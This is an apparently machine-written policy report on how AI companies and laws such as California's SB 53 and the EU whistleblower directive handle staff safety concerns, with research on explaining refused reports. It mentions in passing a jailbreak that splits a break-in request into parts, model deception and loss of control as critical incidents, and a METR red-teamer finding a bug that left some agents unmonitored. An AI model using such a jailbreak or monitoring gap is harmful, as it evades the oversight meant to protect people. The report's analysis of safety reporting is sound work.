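A tester whose lead has ignored her findings can try an internal channel before she goes to a regulator or a newspaper. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all have these formal routes for raising concerns, such as a hotline or a named officer. Companies write most of the rules themselves, but since January 2026 a California law has required the largest AI developers to offer a channel and to keep the people who use it informed. Both company policies and the law promise much more about protecting the person who reports than about dealing with the problem.

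### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI (2026) revised its *Raising Concerns Policy* in January. The policy covers everyone who works for the company, including interns and contractors, and divides their concerns into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law or company policy, or creating a workplace health and safety risk. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, for example because a model behaves unsafely or pre-launch red-teaming had gaps.

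OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and gives the case to an investigation team, which collects documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a rule. The person who reported gets an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances.

OpenAI sets no timetable for handling AI safety concerns. It prefers staff to raise them in ordinary work discussions, because judging them takes a lot of context. If that doesn't resolve a concern, staff can take it to Compliance, the department that checks whether the company follows the law and its own rules, or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that Compliance runs. Compliance consults experts and can pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this process is meant to find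 out whether the right people made the decision and had enough information, and that it is not a formal investigation.

Suppose the red-teamer who got a model to help with a break-in by splitting up the request has heard nothing back and calls the Integrity Line. Compliance finds that the advisory group approved the release after reading a summary that gave her finding half a line. It must then decide whether that was enough. If so, it tells her the review is over, and the flaw remains. If not, the group gets her transcripts and may reconsider, which would make the call worthwhile even though nobody has promised her a fix.

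Companies have a good reason to treat the two kinds of report differently. An investigator can usually establish from records whether someone took money, but honest experts can disagree about how bad a flaw is, and a compliance officer is poorly placed to overrule them. OpenAI warns that safety concerns may not always be resolved to the employee's satisfaction. But the difficulty of judging safety concerns doesn't explain the missing deadline, because telling someone after 30 days that a review is still going on takes no technical judgment.

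It can also be hard to tell which of the two procedures applies. OpenAI lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework as an AI safety concern, but intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. A tester who notices that a manager skipped a required test should get a review if it was a mistake, and an investigation and an update within 30 days if it was deliberate. She will rarely know which it was, and to get the stricter procedure she has to accuse the manager of breaking the rules on purpose. Many of the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed kept quiet to protect a working relationship, and people like them would probably choose the review.

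#### Talking to outsiders

OpenAI's policy allows staff to report to a government authority at any time without telling the company first. It lists several, including Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline. OpenAI still forbids staff to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

The list of authorities does not include independent safety organisations, and the policy counts unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct. This matters in the dispute over the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he was told in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to such organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But OpenAI had let METR and another outside group, Redwood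 Research, examine internal records about the Hugging Face break-in. An employee who works with outsiders on such a project has to judge in every conversation what the company has authorised them to say.

### Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for staff: an emergency system for incidents in which customers may be using its models to cause harm, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy sets Anthropic's rules for assessing and limiting the dangers of its models. A red-teamer reporting an ordinary flaw would probably use the forum, since the anonymous channel is for violations of the policy.

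Anthropic kept its whistleblowing policy private until late 2025. That November it said it planned to share more soon, according to *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. By 18 December the policy was public, and AIWI had begun to examine it. In the policy, Anthropic treats internal reports of non-compliance with its scaling policy as legally protected from retaliation. AIWI could not yet tell which law this was based on, or how far the policy covered contractors and research partners.

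According to one employee's public description, Anthropic's anonymous channel runs on an outside company's platform. People can reach it from a private device, even after leaving Anthropic, and get a password to return and read and answer messages. AIWI also reports that Anthropic removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements, as OpenAI did after the dispute over its exit agreements.

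A channel for reporting broken commitments covers only what a company has committed to, and companies often rewrite their commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) first took effect in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework that summer. A tester who wants to report a violation has to check which version applied when it happened, because something that broke the rules in one version may be allowed in the next.

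Less is public about the other companies. In July 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had a private policy covering only its own employees (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). It again described its policy as private in the November survey (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). When OpenAI published its revised policy in January 2026, AIWI noted that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still not published theirs. Google urges employees in its public code of conduct to speak up if they see something that isn't right, but that is general encouragement to a very large workforce.

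An unpublished policy may still be good, and current staff can presumably read it. But job applicants can't compare it with a rival's, and outsiders can't check whether the company follows it. AIWI argues that without publication, nobody can assess whether insiders and the public can rely on a company's internal system.

### California's law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is the first of these texts that a company can't rewrite. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. "Large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have stricter duties.

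SB 53 bars companies from punishing "covered employees" for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The protection applies to reports made to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, anyone with authority over the employee, and covered colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an incident is, roughly, harm from a catastrophe that a model helped to cause, a theft of model weights or a loss of control that does actual harm, or a model's deception of its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

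Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Every month, they must tell the person who reported how the investigation stands and what the company has done in response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with the company's officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

The quarterly rule may help the red-teamer more than the monthly one, because a disclosure under SB 53 goes to the directors without passing through her lead or the summary for the advisory group. But the act doesn't specify how much detail the directors must get, so a company could try to satisfy it with a summary too.

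SB 53 also makes it easier to win a case over retaliation. An employee who sues after being fired must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge deciding whether to issue an emergency order must also consider whether the company's action would deter other covered employees from using their rights.

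Whether this would help the researchers OpenAI fired depends on whom they spoke to and about what. A board member might count as a person with authority over an employee. METR is neither a government authority nor part of the company, so this part of the act would not protect someone who told METR about a danger.

#### Who is left out

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises the law's definition of a covered employee as unclear. The definition could include only the members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks, or it could extend to anyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model is a critical safety incident if it causes damage. A court may have to decide, and an employee who wrongly assumes she is covered could lose her job without SB 53's protection.

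SB 53 does not cover contractors, even though AI companies often hire them for red-teaming and safety evaluations. A contractor at OpenAI could report through the company's own channel, but couldn't normally sue under SB 53 if the company then ended the contract. The institute suggests that someone who works full time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

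In January 2026 the institute counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer. Companies have released much more capable models since, so the law probably covers other developers now.

The institute also points out that employees can use the anonymous internal channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but are protected against retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" it. Someone who sincerely reports on weak evidence may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them. The act does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify anonymous reporters.

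Anonymity would do little to protect the red-teamer anyway. She has already sent the transcripts to her lead under her own name, so anyone who reads an anonymous report about split-up break-ins will know she wrote it. Reporting anonymously first would have protected her better, but few people start with a hotline when they expect their lead to listen.

### Europe and Congress

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, gives an employer seven days to acknowledge an internal report. The employer then has up to three months to tell the person who made the report what it has done or plans to do, and why. Since August 2026 the directive has also applied to reports about violations of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

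The directive protects a wider group than SB 53. In the EU appendix to its policy, OpenAI lists contractors, former employees, job applicants, shareholders and volunteers among those covered. The appendix also says people can go to the media or a campaign group and still be protected in some cases, including when they reported internally or to an authority and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limit. SB 53 gives employees no additional right to speak publicly when their reports are not acted on, however long they wait.

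Many safety staff can't use the directive, because they work in California. It also doesn't apply in Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, because Britain has left the EU and has its own whistleblowing law.

In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would protect people who take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups in favour, but in June 2026 the bill was still waiting in a different Senate committee, which Grassley doesn't chair.

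As introduced, the bill would also let employees report a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Under that wording, a tester could report inaction without having to show that the company broke any other rule.

The table compares the rules that are already in force.

| | OpenAI, misconduct | OpenAI, AI safety concern | California, SB 53 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
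| Who is covered | Everyone working for OpenAI | Everyone working for OpenAI | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees for violations of law | People who learn of a breach through work, including contractors and former staff |
| Which concerns count | Breaches of law or policy, workplace dangers | Any possible harm from OpenAI's AI | Catastrophic risks and violations of the act | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, now including the AI Act |
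| Anonymity | Hotline | Hotline | Large developers must offer an anonymous channel | Employers must protect identity; each country decides whether they must accept anonymous reports |
| Who investigates | An internal team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance reviews it with experts | The company | An impartial person or department |
| When the reporter gets an answer | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, update within 30 days | When the review ends, with no deadline | Every month | Acknowledgement in 7 days, feedback within 3 months |
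| If nothing happens | Government authorities | Government authorities | Attorney General or federal authorities | Authorities and, in some cases, the public |

### Findings that are nobody's misconduct

Misconduct channels suit cases in which somebody has broken a rule. The red-teamer found that a model can be tricked, and nobody broke a rule by building a model with a weakness. If she reported it as misconduct, an investigator would ask who had violated which policy, and she would have no answer.

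SB 53 covers reports of catastrophic risks as well as broken rules, but it defines those risks narrowly. There must be a risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

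An evaluator who finds that a model can guide someone through making a biological weapon would qualify, but the red-teamer would not, because a person directs the break-in in her transcripts. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the definition leaves out attacks that a human directs, however large. The OpenAI reviewers who wanted to warn police about the Tumbler Ridge account wouldn't have qualified either, because they feared that one person would commit a shooting, not that a model would do anything on the list.

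The threshold of more than 50 people is unusual. The institute points out that New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. It also worries that the definition will discourage people from reporting, because nobody can predict how many deaths a new kind of flaw might cause. A legislature has some reason to set a high threshold, since a lower one could flood the Attorney General with disputes about ordinary product defects. But the threshold also applies to the internal channel that SB 53 requires, where flooding is much less of a problem.

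SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, and any employee may report that it hasn't. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits not to release a model whose remaining risks are above acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection. The framework covers models that make large cyberattacks easier for human attackers. So if the red-teamer could show that OpenAI released the model with an unacceptable risk of that kind, she would be reporting a violation of the law, even though the risk is not "catastrophic" under SB 53.

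Proving it would be difficult. OpenAI's framework relies on "a holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, so the company could reply that it weighed her transcripts and judged the risk acceptable. She would have a stronger case if the company had skipped a step that the framework requires, such as documenting why it accepted the risk. The law therefore gives companies a reason to be careful about procedure, and may also encourage them to write frameworks that are hard to violate.

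The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. An employee could argue that ignoring a serious known flaw breaches that duty. Regulators and courts have not yet settled how serious the flaw would have to be.

### An answer or a fix

Most of these rules require a reply to the person who reports, but hardly any require action on the report. A company would comply with SB 53 if it truthfully told the same employee every month that it had looked into her report and taken no action. The EU directive goes a little further by requiring "diligent follow-up", which means checking whether the allegation is correct and, where relevant, dealing with the breach.

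It would be hard for a law to go much further than that. If a company had to fix everything its staff reported, any tester, even one who was wrong, could hold up a release. A duty to answer is easier to enforce and still useful, because the company must at least find and read the report. If it must also list what it has done each month, it can't easily agree to a fix and then forget about it, because the next update would be empty.

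A duty to give reasons would help most when an employer refuses to act on a report. The EU directive comes closest to imposing one, because it requires feedback to include the grounds for whatever the employer does. SB 53 requires feedback only on the status of the investigation and the actions taken.

Timing is a weakness in all of them. Suppose the red-teamer reports the flaw through a formal channel on Monday 1 March, and the company plans to release the model on 15 March.

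| Rule | First reply due | Substantive answer due |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misconduct | 3 March | 31 March |
| OpenAI, AI safety concern | No date | No date |
| California, SB 53 | No separate acknowledgement | About 1 April, then monthly |
| EU directive | 8 March | 8 June at the latest |

None of the deadlines would get her an answer before the model is on sale. Lawmakers and compliance departments set them for wrongdoing such as fraud, where an investigator needs weeks to interview people and the evidence remains available. AI developers schedule their work around release dates, and a correct answer two weeks after a release is too late to change the release, though it could still lead to a fix in the model.

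#### Penalties

A large developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a false statement about it, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That penalty doesn't cover a missed monthly update, because a different part of the law requires those updates. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the fine for violating California's whistleblower protections is at most $10,000. That is 0.002% of $500 million, the minimum annual revenue for a large developer.

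A lawsuit is a greater threat to the company than the fine, because an employee who wins can get damages and the court may order the company to pay her lawyers. But someone who still works at the company and whose only complaint is two missed monthly updates is unlikely to sue.

It is also unclear what would happen after a report to the authorities. The institute notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The Attorney General's office could therefore agree with a covered employee's report and still be unable to act on it.

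### Do staff trust the channels?

A company can have a well-written reporting policy that nobody uses. There is little public evidence on whether AI safety staff trust their companies' reporting channels, and most of it comes from people who had a reason to speak.

The thirteen people who signed the *Right to Warn* letter in 2024 clearly wanted more than OpenAI's existing hotline, but so few people from two companies are weak evidence of what the rest of the staff thought. Companies filled in the Future of Life Institute's surveys themselves, so the answers help to establish whether a reporting channel exists, but not whether anyone would risk using it.

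The strongest recent claim of distrust comes from researchers OpenAI fired, who warned in an open letter of a chilling effect on former colleagues, KJZZ reported. OpenAI replied that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company as saying it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

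That confidentiality rule is normal and protects the people who were fired, but it leaves their colleagues unable to judge the case. OpenAI could have made much the same public statement whether the firings were justified or retaliatory, and any evidence that they were justified is confidential. A tester deciding whether to call the Integrity Line has to guess which they were, and may decide not to call. So one disputed dismissal, even a justified one, can reduce trust more than a page of promises about retaliation can increase it.

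Surveys of staff would be better evidence, but only if most staff answered. Suppose a company has 60 safety staff, 12 of them answer an anonymous survey, and 9 of those 12 say they don't trust the hotline. That is 75% of respondents, but the share of all safety staff who distrust it could be anywhere from 15%, if the other 48 all trust it, to 95%, if none of them do. People who have had a bad experience are more likely to answer, and so are people who want to defend their employer. An organisation that advises whistleblowers would have the same problem if it surveyed the people who contact it.

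#### What a busy hotline means

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied records from a company that runs hotlines for many American employers in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). They found that companies that received more internal reports later faced fewer serious lawsuits and smaller government fines. A high number of reports seems to be a sign that employees expect someone to listen and that managers hear about problems while they can still deal with them, so a fall in reports is not necessarily good news.

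The study can't show that the reports prevented the lawsuits, because well-run companies may both attract more reports and get into less trouble. General corporate hotlines also mostly receive complaints about matters such as harassment or accounting, where ignoring a problem often leads to a lawsuit. If a company ignores a flaw in an AI model and nobody exploits it for two years, the company will look no worse during that time.

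Still, the result is a reason not to treat a lack of reports as evidence of safety. If safety staff at one AI company filed forty formal concerns in a year and staff at a similar company filed two, the second company should worry more. Its staff may be solving problems in ordinary conversation, which OpenAI says it prefers. They may also have stopped expecting formal reports to achieve anything. Directors of large developers could begin to distinguish these explanations by comparing the number of disclosures in their quarterly SB 53 reports with what testers say when asked directly.

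From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports the office receives from covered employees. Employees who go to the Attorney General have often tried the company first, so a large number of reports could mean that internal channels are failing. A small number would be harder to interpret, because few safety findings meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

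## What helps when a company decides not to act on a report?

Even a company that answers every report on time will turn many down, because it can't fix every flaw its testers find. Psychologists have studied similar situations since the 1970s, usually by asking whether people accept a bad outcome more readily if someone listened to them.

### Being heard when nothing changes

Early research on court disputes found that people want to control how they present their case, even when somebody else decides it. *Voice Content* (Menke, 1990) reviews this work and the "fair process effect" that came out of it, in which people are more satisfied with the same outcome when they think the procedure was fair. People may want a say only because it improves their chances of getting what they want, or they may also value it for its own sake, as a sign of respect.

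Lind, Kanfer and Earley separated these explanations in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990) with an experiment in which students worked on a scheduling task. One group gave their opinion before the experimenter set a target for the task. Another group gave their opinion after hearing the target, knowing that their opinion would change nothing. A third group gave no opinion.

The students who spoke before the decision judged the procedure fairest. But those who spoke afterwards still judged it fairer than those who had no say, so the chance to influence the decision cannot fully explain the effect. By this reasoning, a team lead who meets with a red-teamer the day after the company approves a release may still do some good.

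Menke's own experiment, in which 104 students reacted to a simulated performance appraisal, suggests that respect does not replace influence. Respectful treatment and a real chance of affecting the result each made the procedure seem fairer.

In both experiments, students judged a procedure they had encountered only once and had little reason to care about. A tester who believes a model could help criminals has more at stake. She may think the company's refusal to act is fair and still see no point in reporting the next flaw.

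### When being heard makes things worse

In *Distributive and Procedural Justice* (1977), Folger studied how people react when they have a say but it repeatedly changes nothing. Children did a job for pay, and a supposed manager kept an unfairly large share of the money. Some children could tell the manager what they thought of the split, and others could not. Over several rounds, the children's share either rose or stayed low. Children who had a say felt better than the others about a share that rose, but worse about one that stayed low. Researchers call the second result the frustration effect.

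De Vries, Jehn and Terwel (2012) studied "pseudo voice" at a Dutch healthcare organisation. Pseudo voice occurs when managers ask for opinions they have no intention of considering. Of 325 employees invited, 137 rated how much opportunity they had to influence decisions, how far their manager disregarded staff input, and how often they spoke up. Employees who reported more opportunity spoke up more, but this link was weaker among those who thought their manager disregarded staff input. Employees who spoke up less also reported more conflict in their teams.

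De Vries and colleagues concluded that offering employees a say can do harm, but their figures show more clearly that the benefit shrinks as managers disregard employees' views more. The average score for disregard was only 2.08 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reported coefficients imply that the benefit would disappear at about 3.5. Few employees can have rated their manager that badly, so the survey contains little information about workplaces where managers routinely ignore their staff. The survey also took place at one point in time, so it can't rule out the reverse explanation, that people who rarely speak up may assume nobody would listen.

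The survey also asked 14 managers to rate themselves, and they reported slightly more disregard (2.50) than employees perceived. Managers can apparently pretend to listen for a while without employees noticing.

Repetition probably explains much of the disagreement between these studies. The students in the 1990 experiment faced one decision, but the children saw the same unfair split repeatedly. Expectations may matter too. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) found that having a say makes people think they will get what they want. People can attribute one disappointment to bad luck, but after several they start to doubt that the invitation to speak is sincere. The students who spoke too late to change the target were at least not misled, since they knew it was final.

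Whether people believe their views were valued also matters. *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003) describes two studies in which people appraised their own written work after researchers promised them different amounts of influence over its evaluation. Those who felt their views were appreciated saw the process as fairer. The researchers randomly assigned how much influence people were promised, but not how appreciated they felt, so people who were content for other reasons may have felt more appreciated.

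If this account is right, listening to a tester helps only if she thinks she could have changed the decision or knows in advance that she can't. It helps most the first few times the company decides not to act on her reports. A lead who has already approved the release should therefore tell her so before asking for her opinion.

#### A fair refusal can hurt in another way

Brockner, Heuer and colleagues found that people's opinion of themselves depends more on the outcome when the process is fair (*High procedural fairness heightens the effect of outcome favorability on self-evaluations*). Someone who loses has more reason to blame herself when she can't blame an unfair process.

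If a company considers a red-teamer's finding carefully but decides not to act on it, she may conclude that she is a poor judge of risk and not report her next borderline finding. Managers could reduce this danger by separating the quality of the finding from its priority. If a manager says, "Your test was sound, but two other flaws are worse," she knows to keep testing in the same way. If the test was weak, she needs to know that and what was wrong with it.

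### How managers explain a refusal

King, Ryan and Van Dyne (2019), in *Voice Resilience*, found that people whose suggestion was turned down were more willing to speak up again when their manager explained the refusal considerately. King and colleagues traced this to psychological safety, as a considerate explanation made speaking up feel less risky.

Tact may therefore do little for a tester who is not afraid but thinks that reporting is pointless. Sherf and colleagues found that people's belief that they can have an impact predicts how much they speak up better than feeling safe does. To strengthen that belief, an explanation would have to tell her what evidence would have changed the decision. For example, her manager could explain that the flaw will stay because only an expert could exploit it, but that a successful attempt by a novice would change the decision, so that she knows what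 to test next.

One survey gives some support for companies explaining how they handled a report as well as what they decided. Kang and Moon surveyed 550 employees in the United States for *Employees will share their voices when they know the company will listen*. Employees were less likely to stay silent if their organisation valued their views and clearly explained how it handled them. Kang and Moon advise managers to tell employees what became of their input, even when they did not adopt it. They based this advice on the survey and did not test whether companies that follow it hear more from their staff.

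### Colleagues who revive a rejected idea

A refusal isn't always final. *The Voice Cultivation Process* (Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno, 2021) describes a healthcare team whose members differed in profession and seniority. Some ideas from junior members were adopted long after more powerful members had rejected or ignored them, because colleagues repeated the ideas at later meetings, improved them, vouched for them, or showed that they worked in practice.

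In an AI company, a colleague might repeat the red-teamer's multi-part jailbreak on the next model, and another might show that it also works for fraud. Four such results would be harder to dismiss than one, and the red-teamer would not have to be the person who keeps complaining. The study covers only one team, which was trying to improve how a clinic worked, so it can't show how often this succeeds elsewhere. A safety team that wants to delay a release faces stronger opposition than that team did.

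Colleagues also need to know about an idea before they can revive it. A healthcare team hears its members' suggestions in meetings, but an AI company may share a finding about a model's dangerous ability with only three or four people. Restricting access keeps the finding secure, but it also limits who can raise it again.

### Feedback in hospitals

Hospitals have long experience of asking staff to report problems and then failing to tell them what happened. Benn and colleagues reviewed reporting systems that did give feedback, and consulted experts, for *Feedback from incident reporting* (2009). They distinguished five kinds of response:

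- acknowledging the report and telling the person who filed it how it is progressing
- acting quickly on an immediate danger
- warning other staff about the risk
- telling staff what the hospital has done about reported problems
- changing equipment, procedures or training to prevent a repeat

A company that decides not to fix a flaw can still acknowledge the report, warn other testers, and tell staff that nothing will change and why. That explanation is a form of feedback, though probably less encouraging than news of a fix. Benn and colleagues described what hospitals did and recommended combining all five kinds of response, but did not measure how much each one raised reporting.

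Sue Evans and colleagues ran a controlled trial in South Australia, *Evaluation of an intervention aimed at improving voluntary incident reporting in hospitals* (2007). Ten hospital units received training, a one-page form, a telephone reporting line, a new way of managing reports and more feedback, while ten similar units carried on as before. In ordinary wards, the changes led to about 60 extra reports for every 10,000 days that patients spent in a bed (95% confidence interval 24 to 97). For a full ward of 30 beds, that is roughly 66 extra reports a year.

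Reporting clearly rose, but feedback may not have been the main cause. Staff could fill in the new form quickly, and they used it for almost four times as many reports as the telephone line. Evans and colleagues also did not assign the units at random. Later hospital programmes have often also combined training, easier forms and feedback, and many only compared reporting before and after. The hospital evidence therefore supports making reporting easier and more responsive at the same time, but we can't tell from it how much a reply alone would achieve, especially when the answer is no.

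### Proposals for AI developers

Researchers and campaigners have proposed many ways to make AI companies take warnings more seriously. The table covers five that a company could use after deciding not to act on a report.

| Proposal | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| Written reasons from a named decision-maker | In part. Considerate explanations led to more speaking up in research on ordinary suggestions. Naming the decision-maker is untested. |
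| A date for reopening the matter | No. One study observed colleagues reviving rejected ideas without a fixed date. |
| Access to the decision record | No. |
| Anonymous staff surveys by outside reviewers | Surveys are common, but whether they lead to more or franker reports from AI safety staff is untested. |
| Escalation through several levels | No. Outside evaluators have worked inside two AI companies, but neither visit was a trial of escalation. |

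#### Reasons with a name on them

Explaining a refusal in writing takes little time if the explanation is short. Suppose managers turn down twenty findings before a release and spend twenty minutes explaining each refusal. That takes less than seven hours, while fixing those findings at three days each would take sixty days. The red-teamer would learn who made the decision and could show that person new evidence instead of putting the finding back in the queue.

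Explaining each refusal takes much longer if lawyers get involved. Plaintiffs may one day read the explanations in court, so a company has an incentive to check each one and remove anything that sounds like an admission. At two hours per refusal, the legal review would take a full working week. The result might be a sentence such as "We considered all available information and judged the residual risk acceptable", which protects the company but could be a reply to any report. A tester who received that reply three times would have good reason to think that nobody had considered her reports.

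A usable reason for not acting on a report gives the employee who filed it something she can check, such as the test result that persuaded the manager or the evidence that would reverse the decision. A company could let managers record such reasons in plain language and accept the real risk that some will look bad later. A vague explanation also looks bad if the reported flaw causes harm.

Naming the decision-maker also has a drawback. A manager who has signed a refusal may be embarrassed to change her mind, so someone else should probably review the matter if it comes up again.

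#### Reopening the matter

A postponed report can go unresolved forever if nobody has to look at it again. If the company sets a date to review it, such as 1 June or the start of testing on the next model, managers must then either act or refuse again, and the tester knows how long she has to gather evidence.

Managers should reopen some refusals sooner because the facts or the rules have changed, as they did with Andrew Harris's login flaw and the Tumbler Ridge account. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists events that should prompt outside evaluators to reassess a company, including a large increase in a model's capabilities, a serious incident and evidence that a safety control has failed. A company could use the same events to decide when to reopen refused staff reports.

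Reopening a report could also help a tester who has become too pessimistic. In the earlier numerical model, a red-teamer stops filing minor findings after managers ignore two of her reports. If they reopen one and fix the flaw, her estimate of the chance that they will act on a report rises from a third to a half, and minor findings are worth reporting again.

Reviewing refused reports on fixed dates takes up managers' time with old arguments. If a company refuses 100 reports a year and reopens each one every quarter, it soon has several hundred reviews a year on top of its new reports. It would have to limit fixed dates to serious findings, or close a matter after a second refusal unless someone brings new evidence.

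#### The decision record

OpenAI's staff can already ask for a summary of test results and the advisory group's recommendation. A fuller record would list each serious report with the decision, the reasons and the date for review. A red-teamer could then check whether her finding reached the people who approved the release or was cut to half a line before it got to them. Her colleagues could also see the finding and raise it again.

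Such a record would also list the company's unfixed weaknesses, so the company would badly want to keep it from leaking. It could leave out the transcripts and describe each flaw only in general terms. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) suggests a similar compromise for outside reviewers' reports, which employees could read in lightly redacted form under non-disclosure agreements. The company could also log who opens the record, but a tester who fears being suspected of a leak may then prefer not to open it.

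#### Asking staff through outsiders

Homewood and colleagues propose that independent reviewers check whether AI companies follow their own safety policies. They cite research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not shared with senior management. In an anonymous survey, the reviewers could ask all safety staff whether they had withheld a serious finding in the past six months, and whether anyone had explained the company's most recent decision not to act on one of their reports. These questions would be more useful than a general one about trust, because the reviewers could compare the answers with the company's records.

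For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR used a questionnaire to ask Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI detailed questions about their models and how they monitor them. But the companies supplied the answers themselves, and a company is unlikely to report that its testers have given up on it.

Outside reviewers also carry risks. Staff may censor themselves, and Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators can't see. In a team of eight, a detailed answer can identify its author even without a name, so the reviewers would have to keep the raw answers from the company. Reviewers can also leak information. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused through third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, or about twelve a year. This suggests that known cases are uncommon, but a single leak of a dangerous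 method could do serious harm.

#### Escalation

Charnock and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for what should happen when a company does not act on a finding. It covers embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside an AI company with access similar to its employees'. A named senior employee responsible for safety would receive the evaluators' findings and be accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As a later step, the most serious concerns could go to a government body if everyone inside the company had failed to deal with them.

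The company would also have to publish which recommendations it accepts, how and when it will carry them out, and why it declines the rest. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter, listing the recommendations the company had not yet addressed. The company could remove sensitive details from these reports, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. An accepted recommendation would be hard to forget because it would reappear in each report until the company carried it out.

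The proposal covers evaluators' findings, not staff reports. The red-teamer would benefit only if an evaluator learned of her report, in an interview or from the company's files, and took it up. A company could give staff reports the same three levels, but it would receive far more reports from staff than from a few evaluators, and would need a rule for which ones can move up a level. Charnock and colleagues leave open which criteria should trigger escalation, even for evaluators' findings.

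Experience with outside researchers is so far limited to two short visits. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor its AI agents. One of the bugs the employee found had left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. METR's public account describes no formal procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to act. The visit shows that a company can respond quickly to a finding it agrees with, but not how it would treat one it disputes. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research spent six days investigating the Hugging Face break-in, on terms that let OpenAI remove almost any non-public information from their report.

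Each level of escalation also takes time. Suppose the red-teamer reports her flaw on Monday 1 March, two weeks before the release, and her lead and the senior safety employee each take a week to refuse it. The board would receive the report on 15 March, the day the model goes on sale. If the company holds the release until the board answers, any tester could delay it by weeks, including one who is wrong. When a company breaks its own safety policies, Homewood and colleagues suggest a compromise of delaying certain actions until it complies in key areas. For staff reports, a company could send findings about the most severe risks straight to the board and hold the release for them, while other findings go through each level without delaying it.

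Reporting to a government body would put more pressure on a company than reporting to its board, since a board can share management's interest in an early release. But Charnock and colleagues concede that it would expose companies to legal and reputational risks, and could make them less willing to let evaluators in. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, a company that objects to government reporting can refuse to be assessed at all.
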